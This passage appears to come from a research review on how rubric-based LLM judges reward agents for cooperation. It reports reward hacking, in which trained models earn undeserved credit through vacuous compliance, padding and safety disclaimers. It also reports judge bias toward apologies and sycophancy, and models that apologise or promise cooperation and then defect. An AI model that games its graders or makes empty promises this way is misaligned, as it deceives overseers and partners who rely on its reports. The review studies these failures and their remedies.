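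Before training, the weak judge agreed with the reference majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% of both. The 82.9% figure doesn't establish that the weak judge is adequate for medicine, because an average over ordinary responses doesn't show how the remaining errors will affect training.

To measure this, the team listed the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous check, repeating the check every 25 training iterations. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously reject four, the rate is 40%.

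| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, most of the model's new credit was undeserved by the reference judges' standard. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Quality also suffered on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model's score peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, while under the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain.

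Each main configuration had only one training run, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat run. The reference judges can also make mistakes. The strong training judge agreed with human experts about as well as the individual reference judges did, so some of the credit it gave and they rejected may have been deserved. This is less of a concern for the weak training judge, which agreed less with the experts and whose exploitation rate rose steeply.

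### Three ways a judge gives undeserved credit

The team collected 53,447 cases of rejected credit and had language models describe and sort them. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The table adds examples of how each mistake could occur in a rubric for the shared project.

| Mistake | Share | Cooperation criterion | Message that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Apologises for the delay and sends the file | "So sorry about the wait!" |
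| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says which records still need work | "Nearly there, just a few stubborn rows left." |
| Matching the topic and missing the specific point | 29.4% | Explains why the March sales are missing | "Thanks for asking about March, those figures matter to me too." |

The proportions stayed nearly constant throughout training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge produced about seven times as many cases. During training, the agents seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more often without finding new kinds.

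Some rubrics are worded so that an agent can get credit for doing only part of what a criterion lists. The judges were instructed that every part of a criterion must hold, except in lists that begin with "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. So an agent could satisfy "keeps the partner informed, such as by reporting progress, problems and delivery times" by reporting only a delivery time, even if it had concealed a serious problem.

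*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges give credit when the required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content made some difference, but most awards didn't depend on it.

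Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met. This is the medical finding closest to performative cooperation, because the criterion required an act and the judge accepted a remark on the same topic instead. A judge that makes this mistake could also credit an agent for offering help when it had only said that teamwork matters.

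### Rewarding presence more than penalising faults

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the original medical model with the version trained under the strong judge. The reference judges favoured the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they rated overall quality without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, the judges favoured the trained model under the rubric and the original on overall quality.

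The ratings without the rubric used a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The instructions for these ratings may have widened the disagreement, because the judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a short, accurate response above a longer one with several errors. A judge more tolerant of length might have rated the trained model higher, though the loss of factual correctness would remain.

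The team attributes the problem to what the rubrics rewarded. They sorted 12,956 criteria by whether each rewards including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, or penalises a fault, such as a false statement. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and fault-based criteria only 8.6%. Training raised the model's score on presence-based criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on fault-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. This evidence is correlational, since the team did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric would remove the problem.

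Rubrics for cooperation could easily become just as lopsided. A designer can quickly list things a cooperative agent should do, such as thanking its partner, sharing a plan and acknowledging requests. Faults are harder to list and to see. "Does not withhold information the partner needs" is an essential criterion, but a judge can't apply it without knowing what the agent knew and what the partner needed. If an agent leaves out an important warning, its log may look exactly like the log of an agent that had nothing to warn about.

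Moving weight to faults helps only up to a point, because the reward formula gives an agent credit for every fault it avoids, and the easiest way to avoid faults is to do very little. If half the weight were on faults, an agent using the near-empty safe style could reply "Noted, thanks!" to everything and score at least 0.5. A rubric also needs some criteria that require substantive help, and the judge needs a way to confirm that the agent gave it.

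### Using a stronger judge

The most direct remedy is to replace the weak judge with a stronger one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the strong judge stopped the exploitation rate from rising and reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it costs much more to run, and it has to score every response sampled during training.

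The reference judges still rejected a substantial share of the new credit, and they still preferred the original models to the trained ones when they set the rubric aside. With a cooperation rubric, a stronger judge should be better at distinguishing "I'll send it soon" from "Here it is". But a judge that can read only the message log can't tell whether the attached file contains clean records, however strong it is.

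### Hiding some of the criteria

Another approach keeps the cheap judge but changes which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of the rubric at every training step. With m set to 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the others, the reward becomes

R = Σ m·w·g / Σ m·w.

The grader scores all 16 responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Repeatedly omitting a criterion is meant to make a shortcut for satisfying it earn reward less reliably.

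In one set of experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge on separate benchmarks. When no grading criteria were dropped, the largest medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for it climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The models reached similar peaks either way, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality.

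Nearly every result comes from a single run, so small gains are uncertain. On medicine, the medium-sized model scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria removed, but when Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run, it scored only 23.1%. The large model's improvement in science is more convincing because it is larger than the gap between those two dropout runs and appeared at two dropout rates.

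Dropout also works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward courtesy and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which removes the shared signal half the time. In the runs they compared, this raised reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain depends on the disappointing repeat run.

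Even with half the criteria removed, the training judge gave the largest models credit that the reference judge rejected on 37.2% of medical criteria and 29.5% of science criteria. Yang and colleagues show that, before a final rescaling step, randomly dropping criteria shrinks the average advantage of every criterion by the same proportion. Easy signs of cooperation, such as thanking a partner, would therefore still be rewarded on average. Dropping criteria also can't make up for ones the full rubric lacks, such as whether the file arrived.

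### Revising the rubric during training

The rubric can also change in response to the model's behavior. Fan and Yoon alternate between training the model and adjusting its rubric. After each training stage, a separate grading pass finds which groups of criteria the model fails most often, and those groups gain weight within fixed limits. A language model then proposes clearer wording for a criterion. In their example, "asks for the patient's location" is clearer than "considers the patient's location," which a vague remark could satisfy. They accept a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judges on held-out responses and a separate check finds that the original requirement is intact.

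The method also makes it harder for an agent to earn credit for empty compliance. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies the requirement, contains the required information or action, and is supported by the available evidence. The agent receives the lowest of the three scores. A promise to send a file would earn 0 if the judge gave it 0.9 for satisfying the requirement but 0 for containing the file. The judge would still need access to the project folder to catch an agent that wrote "file attached" without attaching one.

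MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed judge in all 21 comparisons across medical tasks. On one difficult benchmark, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.56 to 13.02, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.28 without the adaptive rubric. Each configuration had only one run, so small differences like this one are weak evidence.

Fan and Yoon also retrained the model from scratch using only the final rubric, which recovered just 5.0% of the improvement on that benchmark and 20.7% on a dental imaging benchmark. The benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the rubric as the model's mistakes change, so a designer can't simply copy the finished rubric into another project.

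Changing the weights can make results worse. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's sampled responses receive different verdicts. Its reference score was 27.0%, against 28.2% with the rubric unchanged. They suspect that the method concentrated training on the criteria the model was already learning to game. Fan and Yoon's method may have had a different result because it uses a grading pass separate from the training reward and limits how far each weight can move, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

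Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a model change together, they can enter a feedback loop in which the criteria drift towards what the model already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by preserving the original requirements. This also prevents their method from adding a requirement the designer forgot, so a rubric about courteous updates might become very precise about them and still omit the handover.

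### Knowing when to stop

If a model improves before it starts gaming the judge, stopping training at the right time would keep most of the benefit. Reference judges can identify that time, but running them throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal called the self-internalization gap, which takes less compute because it needs only the model itself.

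The team shows the model a prompt together with its rubric and samples ten responses. They then measure how probable the model finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric)],

with each log probability averaged over the tokens in the response. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write, unprompted, what it would write if it could see the criteria.

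Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end of training and never indicated when to stop. The gap was closest to zero midway through training, within 100 steps of when the reference judges' scores peaked. Across the four main runs, its correlation with those scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping by the gap would have given a reference score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping by the training reward.

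A designer can use the signal to decide when to stop, but it doesn't fix the judge. It also depends on the model responding well when it can see the rubric. The medical model did so even before training, scoring 0.75 with the rubric in view and about 0.25 without it. An agent might instead respond to a cooperation rubric by writing more persuasive promises, and the gap would then close as those promises became habitual.

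The gap also cannot show what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge runs, it kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

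## Courteous and relationship-building messages

The models in those grading experiments had no conversation partner. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model for conversations between two agents and rewarded it directly for messages that strengthen the relationship. They also trained versions without that reward, so their results show how rewarding rapport affects the rest of the agent's performance.

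The conversations take place in a role-playing environment that *SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced. Each agent gets a character, a scenario and a goal that the other agent can't see. In one scenario, two people are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and one wants to persuade the other to share it. When the conversation ends, a language-model judge scores each agent on seven dimensions. Goal completion, from 0 to 10, measures how far the agent achieved its goal. The relationship score runs from −5 to 5 and is positive if the conversation brought the characters closer. Knowledge, from 0 to 10, measures how much new and important information the agent gained.

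An agent can get a high goal score without cooperating. For example, an agent whose goal was to keep the blanket could score 10 by keeping it and leaving its partner cold.

### How single messages earn a reward

Yu and colleagues started with conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters. GPT-4o then read each finished conversation and scored every message for its contribution to one dimension at a time, giving 0 for no impact, 1 or 2 for moderate impact and 3 for significant impact. It was instructed to consider how the partner responded and to ignore the quality of the message itself, so a misleading claim that wins a negotiation could score well.

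The reward for a message on one dimension is

r = G · A,

where G is the whole conversation's score on that dimension and A is the message's contribution, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the conversation scored 9 for goal completion, a message with a contribution of 2/3 gets 6. Yu and colleagues then rescale each dimension so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, and average the three:

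reward = (relationship + knowledge + goal) / 3.

In the shared sales project, "Thanks so much for your patience!" might score 0.9 for relationship, 0 for knowledge and 0.1 for the goal, an average of 0.33. "Which months do you need first?" might score 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7 in the same order, an average of 0.70. The thank-you message would still earn a third of the maximum reward while contributing almost nothing to the file.

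These labels draw on the finished conversation, which isn't available while an agent is still talking. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the grader, to predict the reward from the conversation so far and the new message. The policy, a model of the same size, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then wrote 16 possible messages at each point in a conversation, and the training algorithm reinforced the ones the grader scored highest. The policy received its reward before any partner had replied, because training didn't play out the rest of the conversation.

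### Rapport and the task

The table gives GPT-4o's scores on the 14 hardest scenarios, with the imitation model as the partner.

| Reward in training | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.49 | 3.37 | 6.76 |
| Goal only | 2.49 | 4.94 | 7.21 |
| Knowledge only | 2.56 | 6.06 | 6.93 |
| Relationship only | 3.61 | 4.92 | 7.24 |
| All three | 3.41 | 5.53 | 7.81 |

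Rewarding rapport does not seem to have made the agent neglect its goal for pleasant chat or give in whenever its partner objected. With the relationship reward, the agent's goal score was 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from rewarding the goal itself. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the relationship reward did slightly better, with 8.33 against 8.11. This is good evidence that rewarding rapport need not hurt task performance.

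A likely explanation is that rapport helps an agent get its way. People are more willing to share a blanket with someone who has been considerate, and language models playing people may behave similarly. But because the goals are private, the result shows that rapport helped the agent that built it, but not whether the partner also benefited.

The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. When Yu and colleagues kept all three rewards but gave the goal twice the weight of the others, the goal score was 7.05, lower than with equal weights or with the goal reward alone. There is no obvious reason for an intermediate weighting to do worse than both, so some of the differences probably come from variation between training runs.

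### Whether the agent gamed its judge

Yu and colleagues argue that no reward hacking occurred. They tested their agent with a different partner, a different judge and human raters, because they reasoned that an agent that had only learned to exploit its training setup would lose its advantage with any of them.

The agent trained on all three rewards had the highest goal score with each of five partner models. Its lead over the agent trained only on the goal ranged from 0.10, when the partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 0.84. With five different judges, its lead ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. Human raters also scored it highest, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison below includes the earlier method from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly.

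| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Between the first two rows, the judge's score rose by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39, so the judge tracked the human raters well. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards then raised the judge's score by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09. Most of the improvement that the judge measured from rewarding rapport and curiosity therefore did not appear in the human scores.

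We would expect this pattern if the agent had learned to write messages that model judges overrate, but it isn't proof. The human raters scored only 28 conversations per method, and Yu and colleagues give no margin of error for the human averages, so the real human gain could be zero or several times larger than 0.09. The judge's averages match those for the full benchmark of 140 conversations, so the human and judge averages may not cover the same conversations. The correlation between human and model scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.87, which means the judge got better at telling which conversations had gone well, though it could still have scored all of them too generously.

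Wang and colleagues had already found such overrating in the same environment. GPT-4 rated their best trained model almost as high as an agent based on GPT-4 itself (5.71 against 5.89), but human raters saw a much wider gap (4.29 against 5.25). Training also produced real improvements, as human raters scored the trained model's effect on relationships 1.91 points higher than the original model's. But GPT-4 overestimated the model more as training optimised for GPT-4's scores.

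Five judges agreeing is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may all overrate the same things. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) also tried several judges in this environment, and cautions that nobody had validated the alternative ones against human ratings there. The five judges may all favor longer messages, for example. The agent trained on the goal alone averaged 52 words per message, and the agent trained on all three rewards averaged 77, over about the same number of turns. Yu and colleagues present the longer messages as a sign that the agent had not collapsed into short, formulaic replies, but the judges could equally have scored the agent higher because its messages were longer.

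None of these checks measures how the agent behaves under temptation. The conversation ends before anyone has to sleep in the tent, so a character who agrees to share the blanket gives up nothing. Even handing it over is only a line of text for the judge to read. An agent disposed to cooperate and one that is only pleasant could therefore get the same score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

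### Graders that prefer polite or agreeable text

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how strongly an apology alone can sway a model judge. They asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In one example, the answer still supplied the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory after apologizing.

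GPT-4o favoured the apologetic copy of an answer by 83 percentage points and GPT-4 Turbo by 97, although a reliable judge would call the two copies a tie. The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate with GPT-4o by 13 points. One judge, Command R, penalised apologies, and Command R Plus almost ignored them.

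A closing offer to help with something else made little difference to most of the judges, and two marked it down, so they were not responding to friendliness in general. Apologies are common in refusals, and refusals are usually safe, so the judges had probably learned to treat an apology as a sign of safety. This finding is about safety, but it is closely analogous to cooperation. A judge trained on many logs in which reliable colleagues apologise for delays could make the same mistake about the cleaning agent. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

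Trained reward models have a related bias toward sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in all five reward models it tested. The four newer models did much better than the oldest, but simple corrections to the models' internal representations did not remove the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on examples that marked the sycophantic, vague or padded answer as worse. This reduced the models' average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

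A grader may reward sycophancy even when told to disapprove of it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The team could see this weight because the reward model was a weighted rubric; it would not have been visible in a grader that outputs only a single score. They replaced the weight with a penalty, which made the model less sensitive to users' opinions.

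Training can amplify a small preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. Training favours convincing promises in a similar way.

All four studies concern agreement with a user, and none measured how often agents agree with one another's mistakes. By analogy, the same bias in a team of agents could reward the cleaning agent for accepting its partner's mistaken belief that the March records are complete. Both messages would look cooperative in the log, but the analysis would be wrong.

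Human graders also like how models phrase things. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three language models to give feedback on performances of varying quality, such as a presentation. Evaluators preferred the models' wording in 66% of comparisons. The preference was probably partly deserved, because the models adapted their wording to the purpose of the feedback at least as well as people did. In a separate multiple-choice test, however, models sometimes softened criticism of a poor performance even when the goal was to inform. An agent trained on such preferences might tell its partner that a sales file "could use a little more work" when half the records are missing.

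### Apologies followed by defection

Unlike the SOTOPIA conversations, the game in *From Apology to Action* gives the agents a reason to defect. Two copies of the same model play a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the donation game, with penalties as the payoffs. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets a penalty of 10.

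The researchers told the agents how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and chose a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages, both agents chose whether to cooperate. This part of the study covered 8,160 games between copies of four models. The table shows how often an agent cooperated after apologising or not. In the first column, the agent had previously defected against a partner that cooperated.

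| Model | Apologised after exploiting its partner | Apologised after mutual defection | Did not apologise after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | too few cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise, and they nearly always cooperated next. Claude was more likely to cooperate if it had apologised. After mutual defection, Mistral was about half as likely to cooperate when it had apologised as when it had not.

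Mistral also apologised when it had done nothing wrong. When it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and it had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised in all 30 games. Its partner apologised too, and then both defected every time. In a second experiment, the agents could also compensate the other player by taking on some of its penalty. Mistral again apologised in all 30 games of this kind, writing about regret and rebuilding trust, but took on none of the penalty. It then defected in every game, while its partner cooperated in 21.

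Offering compensation did not reliably predict whether an agent would cooperate. After exploiting their partners and compensating them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini always cooperated, but Mistral did so in only 60% of cases and Claude in 36%. Compensating a partner was also less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the experiment ended after the next choice and the adjusted penalties didn't count towards anything.

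This study provides direct evidence about courtesy and cooperation when agents can gain by defecting. It doesn't show what effect apologising has, because the agents chose when to apologise. The researchers also didn't reward the agents for apologising, so the study can't show how training on courtesy would change these rates.

### When courtesy carries information

How much a courteous message should change a grader's mind depends on how often cooperative and uncooperative agents send it. In terms of odds,

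odds after the message = odds before × P(message | cooperates) / P(message | defects).

Suppose half of all agents deliver their files, and 80% of those that deliver thank their partners, compared with 40% of those that don't. Agents that deliver are then twice as likely to give thanks, so seeing thanks raises the estimated chance of delivery from 50% to 67%. If training rewards thanks until every agent gives them, both groups are equally likely to do so, and the estimate stays at 50% however warm the message is.

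Mistral apologised in all 30 games in which its partner had defected, so its apologies did not help predict whether it would cooperate. GPT-5.5's apologies after it has defected also add little information, although cooperation nearly always follows them. It apologises so consistently after defecting that knowing which model is playing and what it did last would predict its next move about as well.

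An apology can also predict more or less cooperation, depending on what preceded it. Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologising for its own defection, but less likely after apologising when its partner had defected (48%, against 68% without an apology). A rubric that gives one point for every apology would score both the same. A grader would need to know what happened before the apology and how that particular model tends to behave after one.

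Courtesy is most informative when the agent has not been rewarded for it and its presence varies with the agent's later actions. Designers can still reward it for other reasons, since it may make an agent easier to work with, and Yu and colleagues found no loss in task performance. But once courtesy earns a reward, a grader needs other evidence that the agent is cooperating. The message "Sorry, I deleted the March refunds by mistake, and they're back in rows 40 to 62" includes row numbers the partner can check, which would be just as useful as evidence without the apology.

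## Stated intentions and promises

A grader can check a promise once its deadline passes, but many graders score a message as soon as the agent sends it. At that point, as with thanks, the grader learns little from "You'll have the March file by four" if an agent that doesn't intend to deliver would send it too.

### What free messages can tell a listener

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that people can have a reason to be honest even when their messages don't directly change anyone's payoff. The listener may act on the message, so a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth. The paper rejects both the view of some economists that nobody has a reason to be honest in such cases and the assumption of others that talking leads people to the best available outcome.

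In their example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easier one, and only she knows her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she can say how able she is, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whatever her ability is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

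Many cases fall between these two. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the speaker wants the listener to believe something a little better than the truth. Suppose the cleaning agent has finished some share of the file, with every share equally likely, and wants its partner to think it is 10 percentage points further along. Honest reporting of exact figures can't last, because the agent would add 10 points, the partner would learn to subtract 10, and the agent would then add 20.

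Vague messages can stay honest, though. If "just started" means anything up to 30% and "well under way" means anything above that, the partner will guess 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. An agent that is 20% done would like its partner to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it does better by sending the honest message. The boundary has to be at 30% because an agent exactly there wants its partner to believe 40%, halfway between the two guesses. If the agent wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no boundary would keep the messages honest, and the partner would learn nothing from them. A rubric that gives credit for exact progress figures therefore encourages exaggeration, unless the grader can check the figures against the file.

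### The same promise in three games

Game theorists ask whether a promise, a message about what the sender will do, is self-committing and whether it is self-signalling. It is self-committing if the sender does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they use the same file format and nothing if they don't. "I'll send a CSV" is both self-committing and self-signalling, because an agent that planned to send another format would only hurt itself by promising a CSV.

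The stag hunt is harder. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed in 1990, both get 9 if they hunt the stag and 7 if they both hunt hares. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts hares, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8. The table compares a promise in these two games with "I'll help" in the donation game. It assumes that the partner cooperates if they believe the promise and doesn't otherwise.

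| | Same format | Stag hunt | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff from keeping a believed promise | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Sender's payoff from breaking it | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Gain from being believed, if sincere | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Gain from being believed, if insincere | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In the donation game, "I'll help" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. A sender gains 3 from being believed whether or not it intends to help, so a defector has as much reason as a cooperator to send the message. If both always send it, the result is what *Signaling Games* (2007) calls a pooling equilibrium.

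The stag-hunt promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, because even a player who intends to hunt hare gains 1 if the other hunts the stag. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag gives the players no information about what they will do. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help players coordinate on the stag.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play games in which one player, the sender, wrote down which option they intended to choose before both players chose. In three versions of the stag hunt, senders announced the cooperative option 95% of the time and then kept to it 94% of the time. Without messages, players chose the cooperative option only 29–40% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation 79% of the time but followed through only about one time in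 ten.

The evidence on the stag hunt is mixed. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports experiments that support Aumann. By Charness's account, both players sent messages, and after both had announced the better option, they chose it only 50% of the time. The figure was 96% in a similar game where a player who took the safe option had nothing to gain from the other's choice. Timing may matter too. When Charness had senders choose their action before writing the message, the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. A promise may help undecided people settle on cooperation, but be more of a tactic for people who have already chosen.

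### How language models treated assigned promises

These experiments involved people, and Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games. In three of the games, players decide whether to volunteer for a costly job, order an expensive dish on a shared bill, or go to a bar that may be overcrowded. In the other three, they choose how many fish to take from a shared lake, how much to pay into a common fund, or how much effort to put into a project that is only as good as its weakest contribution.

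In each game, all players publicly announce an action, and then each privately chooses what to do, with no penalty for changing course. Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time in groups of three to five players. They told the model what every player, including itself, had announced, and used the most common of its five answers. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

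The study sorts these deviations by what they would do to the agent and the group if everyone else kept their word.

| Deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

Many of the broken promises were harmless or even helpful. In one scenario, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One agent has announced that it will catch two fish and the others four each, so if they all keep their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the first agent catches only one fish, it saves the lake and earns something itself. The study counts this as a broken promise, but it is what a cooperative agent should do.

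The common fund most resembles the donation game, because paying in benefits the group at the agent's expense. GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83% of these scenarios, always at the group's expense, while Qwen3-30B never broke it. Qwen3-30B's record isn't good evidence of a cooperative disposition, because the model may mostly have been repeating what it had announced. In about 80% of the weakest-contribution scenarios, it kept to its announced effort even though another choice would have given it a higher payoff without hurting the group.

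Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models, so that every model faced the same temptations and the decision to break a promise stayed separate from the decision to make one. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well, which is plausible but untested. A model might treat a promise it chose as more binding, and it would probably never choose some of the assigned ones, such as a promise to take a catch that destroys the lake. The instructions also told the models to maximise their own payout, which may have encouraged them to break their promises. The study is direct evidence that models often abandon an announced action when told to maximise their payout, but it doesn't show how often they break promises they chose themselves, or how training on promises would change that.

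GPT-5.1 then read the models' stated reasons for 20,428 broken promises. In 49.6% of cases the reasons did not mention the promise, and in another 4.3% they mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this behaviour looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. That conclusion depends heavily on which models they included. These two groups together made up 85% of cases for GPT-5-mini and 89% for GPT-5-nano, but only 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Excluding the two small GPT-5 models lowers the overall figure from 54% to 42%. The prompt also asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have recognised the conflict without mentioning it. Even so, a grader that searches an agent's reasoning for an intention to deceive would miss many broken promises.

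### Accurate messages that nobody uses

A promise can also be accurate but useless. Suppose the cleaning agent writes either "file today" or "file tomorrow" each day and always delivers when it said it would. Its partner never reads the messages and checks the folder every hour instead. A grader comparing messages with deliveries would find perfect agreement, but swapping the two messages would not change what the partner does.

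*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what another agent does. The cleaning agent shows positive signalling, but its partner doesn't show positive listening.

One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's messages m and its later actions a:

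SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

It measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next action. If the cleaning agent delivers on half of all days, its score is 1 bit, the highest possible with two equally likely actions.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games with randomly changing payoffs, letting them exchange messages before acting. The messages came to predict the sender's actions. But this link barely changed when the team replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the messages could not have been helping anyone in those runs. In the smallest games, the senders' consistency score was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it. The link arose because the same network produced both the messages and the actions, and it almost disappeared when the team used separate networks.

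These agents started with no language, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) makes the same general point, that informative messages don't guarantee communication because the receiver may ignore them.

Lowe and colleagues recommend detecting listening by changing a message and measuring how the receiver's choice of action changes. Deleting messages is less reliable, because the unfamiliar input alone may make a neural network do worse. In the sales project, a tester could replace "file today" with "file tomorrow" and see whether the partner changes its plans.

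### Rewarding agents for keeping their word

Shi and colleagues leave penalties for inconsistency to future work. An obvious approach is to reward an agent when its actions match its messages, but speaker consistency would be a poor measure to use. An agent that always promises to help and always does so scores zero because its message never varies. An agent that helps half the time and always does the opposite of what it says gets the maximum score because its messages predict its actions perfectly.

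It makes more sense to penalise broken promises directly. Suppose an agent earns p for making a promise and loses k if it breaks it, while keeping the promise costs c. Its options are then worth:

- Stay silent: 0
- Promise and help: p − c
- Promise and don't help: p − k

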